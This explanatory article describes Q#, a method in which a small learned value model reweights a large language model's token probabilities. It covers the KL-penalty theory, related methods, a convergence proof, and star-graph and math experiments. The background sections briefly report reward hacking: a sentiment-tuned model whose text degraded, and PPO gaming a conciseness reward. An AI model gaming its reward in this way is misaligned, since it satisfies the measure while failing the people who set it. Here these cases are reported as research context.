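# Q# (Q-Sharp): value-based distributional reinforcement learning for language model post-training

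## Before 2025: training with a KL penalty, and decoding guided by value estimates

Q# (pronounced "Q-sharp") is a method that improves a large language model's answers without changing the model. A second, usually much smaller model estimates, for each candidate next token, how good the finished answer is likely to be. These estimates raise or lower the large model's probabilities for those tokens. Zhou, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Q♯* in February 2025 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

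A language model is a network that takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it to predict the next token in large amounts of text. They then post-train it, using reinforcement learning to make it more likely to produce answers that score well on some measure, such as correctness or human preference. Most post-training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. A smaller body of work leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the probabilities during generation. Q# developed from this work, but it takes its objective from the methods that change the weights.

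### Text as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and collects rewards. For text, the state is the prompt plus everything generated so far, and the action is the next token, which is appended to form the new state. A policy is a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, given the text so far, so a language model is already a policy. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, built a software library based on this description. They also pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 have about 50,000 tokens to choose from at every step, orders of magnitude more actions than most reinforcement learning algorithms handle.

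The reward normally comes only at the end, when a mathematical solution has its final answer or a chat reply is complete. This makes it hard to tell which of several hundred tokens deserve the credit, so the usual remedy is to estimate the value of unfinished text. The reference model is the language model before this stage of training. The reference Q-function, Q_ref(x, y), is the average reward when the reference model continues from text x followed by token y. In principle, one can estimate it by appending y to x, having the reference model finish the text a hundred times, and averaging the rewards.

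Suppose a half-written solution can continue with token A or token B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7, but its completions reach the right answer 60% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Q_ref is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. The worse token has the higher probability, which post-training should correct.

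### The KL penalty

How far to correct it is a separate question, because a reward function only approximates what people want. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. When they did not limit how far the model could drift, the reward rose easily, but the text became less natural, as measured by an ordinary language model. This is called reward hacking, in which output scores well but misses the purpose of the reward function. Zhou and colleagues also warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before.

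The standard protection is a charge for moving away from the reference model. KL divergence measures the distance between two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = average, over tokens z drawn from p, of ln( p(z) / q(z) )

It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as p favours tokens that are improbable under q. KL-regularized reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes

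E_π [ Σ_h ( r(x_h, y_h) − η · KL( π(· | x_h) ‖ π_ref(· | x_h) ) ) ]

where h counts token positions, r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model, and E_π is the average over texts that π generates. The number η (eta) is the price of drift, and a small η allows more steering. In the example, raising the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.96 lifts the expected reward from 0.32 to 0.58, if the reference model writes the rest. The KL divergence of that move is about 1.0. At η = 0.1 the move costs 0.1 and is worth making, while at η = 1 it costs 1.0 and is not.

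This objective has an exact solution. For whole answers, it is

π*(answer | prompt) = π_ref(answer | prompt) · exp( r / η ) / Z(prompt)

so each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The catch is Z, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible answer, and with 50,000 choices per token nobody can compute it. Much of what follows is a matter of getting around Z.

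### Changing the weights

Policy-based methods train the model's own weights to approximate the exact solution. The oldest, REINFORCE, samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that each answer becomes more probable in proportion to its reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) stabilizes training with a critic, a second network that estimates the value of unfinished text under the current policy. It also uses clipping, which removes the incentive to move an answer's probability outside a fixed band around its previous value in a single update. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express the reward as η times the log of the ratio of the new probability to the old, plus a term containing Z. That term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted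 from the other. DPO can therefore train directly on pairs of answers in which people preferred one.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) describe three problems with PPO in *REBEL*. Training holds four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model), each with billions of parameters. Results vary widely with seemingly trivial implementation details, and clipping does not guarantee that the new policy stays near the old one. REBEL uses the same cancellation of Z as DPO, but fits the measured difference in reward between two answers by squared-error regression. This removes the critic and the clipping, but training still sends gradients through the whole language model. Wen Sun, the last author of both REBEL and Q#, raised this problem in his Cornell lecture slides, *Controllable Generation*, where he wrote that above roughly 70 billion parameters "we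 cannot afford to do full parameter optimization".

Once training is over, the fine-tuned model takes no more compute to run than the original. But changing the reward or the strength of the KL penalty requires another round of training.

### FUDGE: reweighting by Bayes' rule

The alternative starts from the observation that a language model's output is just a list of probabilities, which one can edit before drawing the next token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted text with a chosen attribute, such as formality, from a model that already existed. Bayes' rule gives the edit directly:

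P(next token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | text so far + next token) · P(next token | text so far)

The last factor is the model's ordinary output. A small classifier estimates the factor before it, the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein took complete texts with known labels, cut each one off at every point, and gave every fragment the label of the whole text. At generation time, the classifier scores the 200 most probable next tokens. Multiplying these scores by the model's probabilities and rescaling gives the new distribution.

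Because the classifier looks ahead, the edit can favour a token that is useful only later. In one test, the method was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's sonnets and had to write the second. The new line had to have the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. In one case it needed ten syllables and a rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" was already a reasonable next word, but the method produced "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. Over 154 couplets, it met all three conditions 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the unmodified one. Automatic measures of grammar and naturalness both got somewhat worse.

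FUDGE needs only the output probabilities of the large model, so a user can swap in a larger model that uses the same tokens. A user can also combine predictors for several attributes by adding their log-probabilities. FUDGE has no explicit penalty for drifting from the large model's original distribution. Yang and Klein noted that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant could strengthen its effect, but they chose not to do this because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

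### Controlled decoding and value augmented sampling

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, a team mostly at Google DeepMind, supplied the price. They replaced the yes-or-no attribute with an arbitrary reward and put a KL penalty on each token. The policy that maximizes this token-by-token objective is the controlled decoding (CD) rule:

π_CD(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( Q_ref(x, y) / η )

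(Mudgal and colleagues write λ for 1/η.) The sum that normalizes these probabilities now runs over single tokens rather than whole answers, so a computer can evaluate it at every step.

For a reward of 0 or 1, Q_ref is simply the probability that the reference model's finished text will succeed. That is the same quantity a FUDGE classifier estimates if its training texts come from the reference model. The two methods differ in what they do with it. Applied to the earlier example, they give:

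| Rule | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| FUDGE | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| CD, η = 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| CD, η = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Mudgal and colleagues trained the value estimator in two ways. The first follows FUDGE. The reference model writes complete answers, and the estimator learns to predict the final reward from every prefix, using squared error. They proved that, under regularity conditions, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss one would ideally minimize. The second, CD-Q, trains the estimate at each prefix to match the estimator's own average prediction one token later, and uses the actual reward only at the last token. CD-Q can therefore train on answers from other sources, but its targets move as the estimator changes. They also tried a coarser form of steering, which samples several continuations of a few tokens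 each and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. This matched the reward of best-of-K, which samples K complete answers and keeps the best, with up to ten times fewer samples.

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, independently arrived at the same rule, with β in place of 1/η. They started from the observation that best-of-N, the same procedure as best-of-K, often beats PPO despite being much simpler. They conjectured that PPO does worse because its critic has to track a policy that keeps changing, and the critic's errors feed back into the policy's updates. A value estimator for a frozen model avoids this feedback loop because its target is fixed.

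Scoring all 50,000 possible next tokens with a second network would be very slow, so Han and colleagues score only the k most probable and give all the others the average of those k values. Each step then takes one pass through the large model and k evaluations by the small one. On a summarization task, GPT-4 as judge preferred their summaries to PPO's about 60% of the time and rated them roughly level with the best of 128 samples, which took at least six times as much computation. When the reward was conciseness, PPO scored higher on it but GPT-4 judged its summaries worse, an instance of reward hacking. They also used the method to teach GPT-3.5 to use tools without access to its weights, and showed that a user can adjust the strength of a preference during generation.

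The rule has a weakness, however. Q_ref averages over continuations that the reference model would write without guidance after the current token, but in actual use the guidance continues to the end of the text. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledged that their token-by-token objective is "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" behind PPO and DPO. Han and colleagues presented the rule as the solution to the full KL-constrained problem, but Zhou and colleagues proved in 2025 that it does not solve that problem in general.

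### The authors of Q#

Zhou and Wang, both at Cornell University, contributed equally to Q#. Its eight authors also include Kianté Brantley of Harvard and Sun, whose Cornell group did much of the work leading up to it. *Kianté Brantley Publications* lists joint papers with Sun from 2019 onwards, and those on language models before Q# mostly concern better ways of changing weights. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) made use of the fact that a text, unlike a robot's task, can be stopped anywhere and restarted from that point any number of times. In one of its schemes, the model in training writes the beginning of a text, a separate guide model finishes it, and the score of the result is used to judge the beginning. Zhou and colleagues cite this scheme as related to the way Q# collects its data. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang,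 Zhan and colleagues, 2024), again with Brantley and Sun among the authors, used restarts to begin the model's practice from partial answers in a dataset of human preferences.

Kianté Brantley's research addresses the misalignment of systems built on foundation models through algorithms that learn from interactive feedback, according to his page at Harvard's Kempner Institute. His published case for value guidance, however, is about computation. He argues in the abstract of a University of Maryland talk, *Train, Reason, and Act Under Value Function Guidance*, that long chains of reasoning make reinforcement learning computationally demanding in both training and use, and that learned value models can reduce both demands. He presents Q# alongside two related methods, one for training weights and one for search.

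His coauthor Nathan Kallus questions more generally, in *LLM Post-Training and Reasoning via Efficient Value-Based RL* (2025), whether the algorithms that "animated robots and conquered Atari" are the right ones for language models at all. Gao and colleagues had already called it odd to fine-tune models with billions of parameters using an algorithm meant for two-layer networks learning control tasks from scratch. Zhou and colleagues base their choice of a small guide for Q# on the premise that judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

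## February 2025: how Q# works and what its proof guarantees

Q# keeps the form of the CD rule but replaces Q_ref, which takes no account of later guidance. Zhou and colleagues use the optimal regularized Q-function, Q*(x, y), which is the best achievable future reward after token y, net of the KL penalty on the tokens still to come. The policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective is then

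π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( Q*(x, y) / η )

This classical result is useful only if one can find Q*. That is hard in most reinforcement learning problems because Q* depends on how the best policy would continue, and the best policy depends on Q*. For text generation, there is a simpler way to find Q*.

### Replacing the recursion with one average

Let V*(x) be the best achievable net reward from text x, before the choice of the next token. The standard method computes both functions backwards from the end:

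Q*(x, y) = r(x, y) + average of V*(x′) over the possible next states x′

V*(x) = η ln E_{y ∼ π_ref} [ exp( Q*(x, y) / η ) ]

For a robot, the next state x′ is partly a matter of chance. For a language model, x′ is always x with y appended, so the average in the first line has only one term and disappears. Substituting the first line into the second and exponentiating gives

exp( V*(x) / η ) = E_{y ∼ π_ref} [ exp( r(x, y) / η ) · exp( V*(xy) / η ) ]

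The last factor is the left side again, one token later. Repeating the substitution to the end of the text leaves a single average over complete continuations:

Q*(x, y) = η ln E_ref [ exp( R / η ) | x, y ]

Here R is the total reward from y onwards, usually the score of the finished answer, and E_ref is the expectation when the reference model writes the rest. Q* describes an optimally steered model, but one can estimate it from the behaviour of the unsteered reference model. Zhou and colleagues present this formula (their Theorem 2.2) as already known from a 2018 paper on planning by Piché and colleagues and from later work on diffusion models. Q# adds a way to learn Q* with a guarantee.

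The formula fails when something random happens between tokens. Suppose a token leads to a fair coin toss, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The true optimal value is 0.5 because no policy can influence the coin, but at η = 0.1 the formula gives 0.93, as though the policy could make heads more likely by choosing later tokens. More generally, Liu (2026) explains in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that when transitions are random, exact conditioning on success changes the dynamics themselves and becomes risk-seeking. The formula therefore applies to text the model writes alone, but not to a conversation in which a user or a search engine adds text the model doesn't control.

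Where the formula holds, Q# can learn Q* by ordinary supervised learning. The reference model finishes many partial texts, and a network learns the reward-to-go distribution, which is how often each level of reward follows a given text and token. Q# then computes the average of exp(R/η) from the predicted distribution. Unlike CD-Q, Q# does not need bootstrapping, in which a network trains on its own later predictions. Zhou and colleagues avoid bootstrapping because it is known to be unstable with deep networks. The distribution does not depend on η, which is used only when the guide is applied.

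If the reward is 0 or 1, the distribution has a single parameter, the probability p that the reference model's finished answer will be right. The token's weight is then

exp( Q* / η ) = p · exp(1/η) + (1 − p)

whereas CD's weight is exp(p/η). On such tasks the guide in Q# estimates the same number as the one in CD. The two methods differ in how they turn it into a weight, and in how they train the estimator.

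### Two worked examples

Take two tokens that the reference model considers equally likely, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, and set η = 0.1. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, Q# gives them weights of about 11,000 and 1,100, a ratio of 10 to 1. CD gives them exp(5) and exp(0.5), a ratio of 90 to 1. The gap widens as η falls:

| η | Q#, first token to second | CD, first token to second |
|---|---|---|
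| 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 10 to 1 | 8,100 to 1 |

When η is small, the term 1 − p is negligible, so Q# weights each token in proportion to p. This reweighting is Bayes' rule for conditioning on success, and FUDGE does the same. CD instead puts all its probability on the single best token, so it loses correct solutions that begin with the other token.

The smaller ratio is correct because the second token does less harm than its 5% success rate suggests. The guidance can still steer towards the continuations that succeed. Conditioning on an event of probability p has a KL divergence of ln(1/p), which is about 3.0 for the second token and 0.7 for the first. At η = 0.1 the resulting penalties are 0.30 and 0.07, so the optimal values are about 0.70 and 0.93, much closer together than the success probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*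 (2026) makes the broader point that the ordinary return of a sampling policy cannot in general replace the optimal regularized target.

Both rules favour the same token in that example, but Zhou and colleagues constructed a small decision tree in which they favour different branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. The right branch leads to a second choice, where the reference model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets nothing. The average reward is 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right, so CD prefers the left. If the reference model gives the two branches equal probability and η = 0.1, CD goes left 62% of the time, while Q# goes right 99.8% of the time. CD's share for the left branch approaches 100% as η falls. CD underestimates the reward it would get on the right because it assumes the reference model will make the second choice unguided. In fact,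 CD would guide that choice too and get the reward of 1 almost every time.

Zhou and colleagues also use the tree to show that CD can drift further than Q# from the reference model. Let p_L and p_R be the reference probabilities of the left and right branches. As η falls to zero, they give the KL divergence as ln(1/p_L) for CD and ln(1/p_R) for Q#, so CD's is higher if the left branch is less likely. But these figures cover only the first choice. At the second, Q# picks an outcome with reference probability 0.05, which adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to its KL divergence. Over the whole path, CD drifts further only if p_L is less than a twentieth of p_R. If the branches are equally likely, CD has both a lower reward and a lower KL divergence than Q#.

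When Q# and CD are compared at the same η, the tree therefore does not support the paper's broader statement that Q# "generally Pareto-dominates" CD. But because π* is optimal, for any reward CD reaches at a given KL divergence, there is an η at which the exact optimal policy reaches at least that reward with no greater divergence.

### Collecting the data and training the guide

The formula asks how the reference model would finish a text, but not who wrote the beginning. In use, the guided model writes the beginning, and it may reach partial solutions that the reference model seldom produces alone. A guide trained only on the reference model's texts, as in CD, can be accurate on those and wrong on the ones that matter. Algorithm 1 in the Q# paper corrects this with a loop:

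1. Pick a random position in the answer, and let the current guided model write up to that point.
2. Let the reference model write the rest, and score the finished answer.
3. Record every token from the switch onwards, together with the text before it and the reward that followed.
4. Add these records to those of all earlier rounds, refit the guide to the whole collection, and start again.

Tokens before the switch get no label, because guided tokens followed them and the outcome is not a sample of what the reference model would have done. Every recorded outcome comes from the same frozen model, so the target never changes and data from early rounds remain valid. The loop comes from imitation learning, where the 2011 DAgger algorithm collects data in a similar way.

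For a reward r of 0 or 1, the guide outputs an estimate p̂ of the probability that r is 1 and trains on the cross-entropy loss, −r ln p̂ − (1 − r) ln(1 − p̂). This loss penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than squared error. For graded rewards, the guide can divide the range into bins and learn a probability for each.

In their mathematics experiments, Zhou and colleagues ran two rounds, training the guide from scratch each time. They collected 16 answers per training question, using the reference model alone in the first round, and discarded every question whose answers were all right or all wrong. This filtering makes hard questions look easier than they are. If the reference model solves a question 5% of the time, the remaining answers are right about 9% of the time.

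### Scoring the candidate tokens

Zhou and colleagues built two kinds of guide. The Q-type takes the text so far and outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary. The V-type takes the text with one candidate token appended and outputs a single number. The V-type was more accurate in their tests and became the default, although a naive implementation would need a separate pass for each candidate token. They suggest it is more accurate because it has fewer parameters and uses more computation per token.

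Two measures keep the computation manageable. First, Zhou and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, score only the most probable tokens. They use the top 20, which in preliminary tests worked about as well as scoring all of them. Second, the guide scores all 20 in one pass. The candidates go in together after the text, and a modified attention mask (the setting that controls which tokens a network can use when it processes another) lets the network use the text but not the other candidates when it processes each one, so the results are the same as those of 20 separate passes.

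Each new token takes one pass through the large model and one through the guide. A guide with 1 billion parameters needs little memory compared with a 70-billion-parameter model, but it processes 20 candidates at each step, while the large model processes one token. The guide adds this computation every time the system generates text.

### The convergence theorem

Zhou and colleagues proved that a modified version of the algorithm approaches the optimal policy. Their Theorem 4.4 bounds the total shortfall over K rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ,

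Σ_k ( V* − V^{π_k} ) ≲ A · V_max · ( √( B · Σ_h Σ_k CV²_{h,k} ) + B · max_h E_h )

where ≲ hides a constant factor and

- V^{π_k} is the net reward of the guided policy in round k, and V* is the best possible;
- A is the number of possible tokens, and V_max the largest possible reward;
- CV_{h,k} is the coefficient of variation of exp(R/η) at position h, its standard deviation divided by its mean, averaged over the texts that round k produces;
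- E_h is the largest value of exp((V_max − Q*)/η) at position h, over all texts the reference model can produce;
- B is ln(1/δ) plus the regret of the fitting procedure, which is the total log-likelihood that the fitted distributions lose to the true one.

If the guide is chosen from a finite set of functions, a suitable procedure keeps the regret to about the logarithm of the set's size. The sum then grows at worst like √K, and the average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/√K. If the reference model's outcomes hardly vary from a given point on, the first term vanishes and the average shrinks almost as fast as 1/K. Learning the distribution, not just the mean, makes this faster rate provable.

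The proof has three steps. First, the guided policy is exactly optimal for its own estimate of Q*, so it loses reward only where that estimate is wrong. Its total loss is at most twice the error in that estimate, summed over the positions in the text. Second, Q* is a function of the reward-to-go distribution, so the error is small when the fitted distribution is close to the true one. The CV and E terms measure how much the exponential magnifies a small error in the fit. Third, a procedure with low regret must produce distributions close to the true one on the data it receives, which come from texts the guided policy generates.

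For rewards of 0 or 1, Corollary 4.5 replaces CV² with (1 − p)/p and E with 1/p. Neither term depends on η, so a weak KL penalty does not by itself make learning harder.

In the NeurIPS abstract, Zhou and colleagues call these the first bounds for deterministic problems that assume only realizability, meaning that the set of functions the guide can represent contains the true one. Earlier guarantees usually also required Bellman completeness, meaning that applying one step of the backward recursion to any function in the set gives another function in the set. Enlarging the set can break this condition. Other guarantees depended on structural measures of the problem's complexity, or on algorithms that track every function consistent with the data, which is computationally infeasible. Q# doesn't need completeness because it never applies the recursion to its own estimates. Its bound also doesn't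 depend on the number of possible states, whereas Liu's sharp rates for KL-regularized learning grow with the number of state-action pairs, which for text would include every possible partial answer.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The factor A is the size of the vocabulary, about 128,000 for the Llama 3 models in the experiments. Even if every other factor in the leading term were 1, the bound would take about 16 billion rounds to fall below 1, the full range of the reward. The bound shows that the method converges, but it is too loose to usefully predict how well a guide performs after two rounds.

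The same factor reflects a difference between the algorithm in the proof and the one in the experiments. In the proof, the algorithm plays a uniformly random token at each switch so that the guide learns about every possible choice. In the experiments, the reference model picks that token, and the theorem does not cover this version. The change is sensible because a random token in the middle of a solution is usually nonsense, and the guide scores only the 20 most likely candidates anyway.

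Realizability is a weaker assumption than completeness, but still a strong one here. It requires a network of perhaps 1 billion parameters to be able to represent the exact probability that a model many times larger will solve a problem from any given point. If judging solutions is easier than producing them, the smaller network could plausibly approximate this probability well, but that doesn't make an exact match likely.

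The 1/p term is a more serious limit. Zhou and colleagues write that the bound is independent of η as long as the reference model has a sufficient probability of solving the problem. Formally, however, p is the chance of success from the worst text the reference model can produce, and not from the prompt. A solution that has just stated a wrong final answer has almost no chance left, and reference models write such solutions all the time. There 1/p is useless, and one has to return to the general theorem. For a 0-or-1 reward, the quantity inside E is exactly

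1 / ( p + (1 − p) · exp(−1/η) )

which rises to exp(1/η) as p approaches zero. At η = 0.1 that is about 22,000, and at η = 0.05 it is about 485 million.

Some requirement of this kind is unavoidable. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved that algorithms that learn by sampling complete answers to prompts need, in the worst case, a number of samples at least of the order of the smaller of two quantities. The first is exp(R_max/η), where R_max is the largest reward. The second is the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any answer. With a 0-or-1 reward and a small η, that factor is about 1/p, with p now measured from the prompt, so in the worst case a guide needs many samples to learn to find answers that the reference model almost never gives.

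Q# has somewhat more freedom than those algorithms because it can restart the reference model from a partial answer. Foster and colleagues show that such restarts can reduce the computation needed, making it depend on how much the optimal policy changes the probabilities of single tokens rather than whole answers, but their result requires Q* to be a linear function of known features. Liu (2026) points out in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that the argument limiting how much the optimal policy can raise the probability of any one sequence also requires deterministic transitions.

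Longer answers also need a more accurate guide, because the theorem adds up errors over all positions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how small errors build up when a guide reweights tokens one at a time. A model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and a text succeeds if it contains no *c*. The correct guided model writes *a* and *b* equally often. If the guide overrates every text ending in *a* by 10%, the guided model writes *a* 52.4% of the time. The difference is barely noticeable in ten letters, but a thousand letters contain about 524 *a*'s instead of 500, and in longer texts the output becomes almost entirely distinguishable from the correct distribution. Accuracy alone would not reveal this drift, because every text still succeeds.

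In their second example, the guide's estimates are within a factor of two of the truth everywhere but lag one token behind, so the guidance has no effect. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that errors do not build up in this way if the guide's estimates are consistent with one another, meaning they are the exact values for some other reward. A network fitted separately to outcomes, like the guide in Q#, is not guaranteed to meet that condition.

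## The 2025 experiments: path-finding and mathematics

Because the convergence theorem is so loose, the practical case for Q# depends on experiments. Zhou and colleagues ran two sets, one on a small path-finding task in which ordinary pre-training teaches models a bad shortcut, and the other on school and competition mathematics.

### The star-graph task

Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the path-finding task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). A star graph G(d, ℓ) has d arms of length ℓ that meet at a central node, and every node has a random number as its label. The model receives the central node, the end node of one arm, and a shuffled list of all the edges. It must write out that arm, starting from the centre. In an example from *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), the graph has twelve arms, the centre is 29, the target is 2, and the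 right answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2.

Only the step from 29 to 12 is difficult. Each later node has a single edge leading outwards, so the model can look up the next one. To choose 12, it has to work out which of the twelve arms ends at 2. Tracing the arm back from the target would be easy, since every node has only one edge towards the centre, but the answer has to begin at the centre.

During next-token training, the model always sees the correct path up to the token it has to predict. It soon learns to look up the next edge, which gives it every node but the first. This shortcut is called the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), the model must then learn the first node without training signal from the later ones, and it memorizes that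 node for each training graph. On a new graph, it picks one of the d arms at random and follows it correctly to the end, so its accuracy is 1/d.

Zhou and colleagues reproduced this failure with GPT-2 small on G(2,5) and G(5,5) and with the larger GPT-2 medium on G(3,8). They trained each model on 200,000 random graphs with their correct paths, then tried to fix the failure using another 200,000. For REINFORCE, they set the reward to 1 for a correct path and −0.1 for a wrong one, because a harsher penalty made the model collapse. DPO and its variant RPO used pairs, each containing the correct path and a wrong one that the pre-trained model had generated. They trained the Q# guide as a classifier on the same pairs, labelling correct paths 1 and wrong ones 0. Because this dataset was fixed, the experiment did not test the data-collection loop of Algorithm 1.

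Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, repeated the experiment on the same datasets and tested each method on 20,000 new graphs. They obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | G(2,5) | G(5,5) | G(3,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 49.9 | 19.8 | 33.2 |
| REINFORCE | 49.2 | 13.1 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RPO | 49.7 | 19.9 | 33.5 |
| CD | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
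| Q# | 99.9 | 97.0 | 98.6 |

The original experiment showed the same pattern. DPO's accuracy fell to zero on the two larger graphs because its loss depends only on the gap between the two paths' log-probabilities, and the gap can widen while both paths become less likely. RPO prevents this collapse, but its model still picks the arm at random.

### Why guidance fixed the shortcut

DPO and RPO used the same pairs as the guide, so the data cannot explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a transformer has difficulty unlearning a shortcut. The guide also has a different task, predicting from each partial path whether it is the right one, and the shortcut does not help with this. At the last node, the prediction only requires a comparison with the target, and each earlier node requires looking one edge further ahead. This gradual increase in difficulty may help the guide learn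 the search that next-token training fails to teach.

CD did as well as Q#, which their formulas explain. Once the reference model has chosen an arm, it almost always stays on it, so its chance of success after the first node is almost exactly 1 or 0. At η = 0.1, both rules then give the right node a weight of about 22,000 and each wrong node a weight of 1. They differ only when the guide is slightly wrong. If the guide gives a wrong node a 1% chance of success, Q# raises that node's weight to about 220, and the model takes it about once for every hundred times it takes the right one. CD raises the weight only to 1.1, so the model almost never takes it. This could explain CD's small lead, which grows with the number of wrong arms. The experiment therefore supports value guidance in general but gives no reason to prefer Q# to CD.

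### Whether training the weights could also fix it

The Q# paper's abstract lists PPO among the methods that can fail to fix such shortcuts, but the star-graph experiments did not include it. REINFORCE ran at a tenth of the learning rate of the other post-training methods. Bobbili and colleagues kept these settings, so their rerun confirms the result but does not show whether better tuning would change it.

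*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training on the fixed set of 200,000 graphs as more challenging than drawing new graphs for every batch, as some other work does. Its remedy is a pre-training objective in which the model also predicts its future internal state. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) instead changes the training texts, adding hints about later nodes that strengthen the learning signal for the first decision. With one version of these hints, a model could solve G(2,10) after generating its own intermediate goal. Both remedies change how the model initially learns the task, whereas Q# repairs a model that has already learned it badly.

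Theoretical results on reinforcement learning for related tasks are mixed. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that rewarding only the final token can lead a transformer to reason through a graph, given the right training data. But the graph in that task consists of two separate chains, and the model must find the end of the chain containing a given node, so it never has to choose between branches. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a task in which a model multiplies a string of +1s and −1s. Some training examples are long and show the intermediate products, while others are short and give only the answer. Retraining the model on its rewarded outputs then amounts to next-token prediction with a different mix of long and short examples.

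Reinforcement learning of this kind can make a model use a sound method more often if it already uses it sometimes, but a star-graph model has no such method. It guesses, and picks the right arm once in d tries. Rewarding a correct guess on one graph does little to help it on the next. The result might be different if the model could write out its search before answering, because it could then trace the arm back from the target.

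### Results on mathematics

The mathematics experiments used GSM8K, which has 1,319 grade-school word problems in its test set, and MATH-500, a sample of 500 harder problems from high-school competitions. The reference models were the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the guide was a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with η = 0.1. These models and benchmarks are now dated, so the differences between methods matter more than the scores. In the table, pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sampled answer, and maj1@8 is the accuracy of the most common answer among eight.

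| Reference model and test | pass@1: reference / CD / Q# | maj1@8: reference / CD / Q# | KL: CD / Q# |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 / 77.8 / 78.4 | 85.8 / 87.2 / 88.1 | 6.39 / 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 / 84.5 / 85.1 | 90.5 / 90.9 / 91.4 | 7.43 / 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH-500 | 25.4 / 24.9 / 27.1 | 34.3 / 34.3 / 37.9 | 15.27 / 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH-500 | 43.9 / 45.3 / 46.7 | 57.0 / 59.0 / 60.1 | 26.8 / 8.69 |

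Q# improved on the reference model in every case, by 9.3 points of pass@1 for Llama 3 on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 2.8 points elsewhere. Its lead over CD was only 0.6 to 2.2 points. Zhou and colleagues give no error bars, but the standard error of a single run is about 2 points on 500 problems and about 1 point on GSM8K. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because both methods answered the same problems and some MATH-500 scores seem to be averages over several runs (24.9%, for example, is not a whole number of problems out of 500). Q# also beat CD in all eight accuracy comparisons, so it probably has a small advantage, though no single result establishes this.

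The mathematics experiments include no policy-based method, which is a larger gap in the evidence. They show that guidance can improve a model's answers, but not how the improvement compares with that from PPO or REINFORCE on the same training questions.

### Drift from the reference model

The two methods differ much more clearly in KL divergence, where CD moved two to three times as far from the reference model as Q# did, with slightly lower accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues varied η on GSM8K validation questions, Q# reached higher accuracy than CD at a given KL divergence, so its advantage does not depend on comparing the two rules at the same η. As η fell, CD's divergence rose steeply until its accuracy dropped below that of the unguided model, while Q# remained stable.

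The two formulas suggest a reason. Suppose two tokens are equally good, with a true success probability of 0.50, but the guide estimates 0.55 for one of them. Q# raises that token's probability relative to the other by a factor of 1.1, however small η is. CD raises it by a factor of 1.6 at η = 0.1 and 12 at η = 0.02, so when η is small, minor errors in the guide can greatly change the text CD produces. Favouring the highest estimate this strongly did no harm on the star graph, where one node was clearly right, but in a mathematical solution many next words are about equally good.

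### Which parts of the method matter

Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured pass@1 on validation questions from the two training sets:

| Version of Q# | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3.1, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of data | 83.5 | 68.5 |
| One round | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| One round, squared error instead of cross-entropy | 81.4 | 65.4 |
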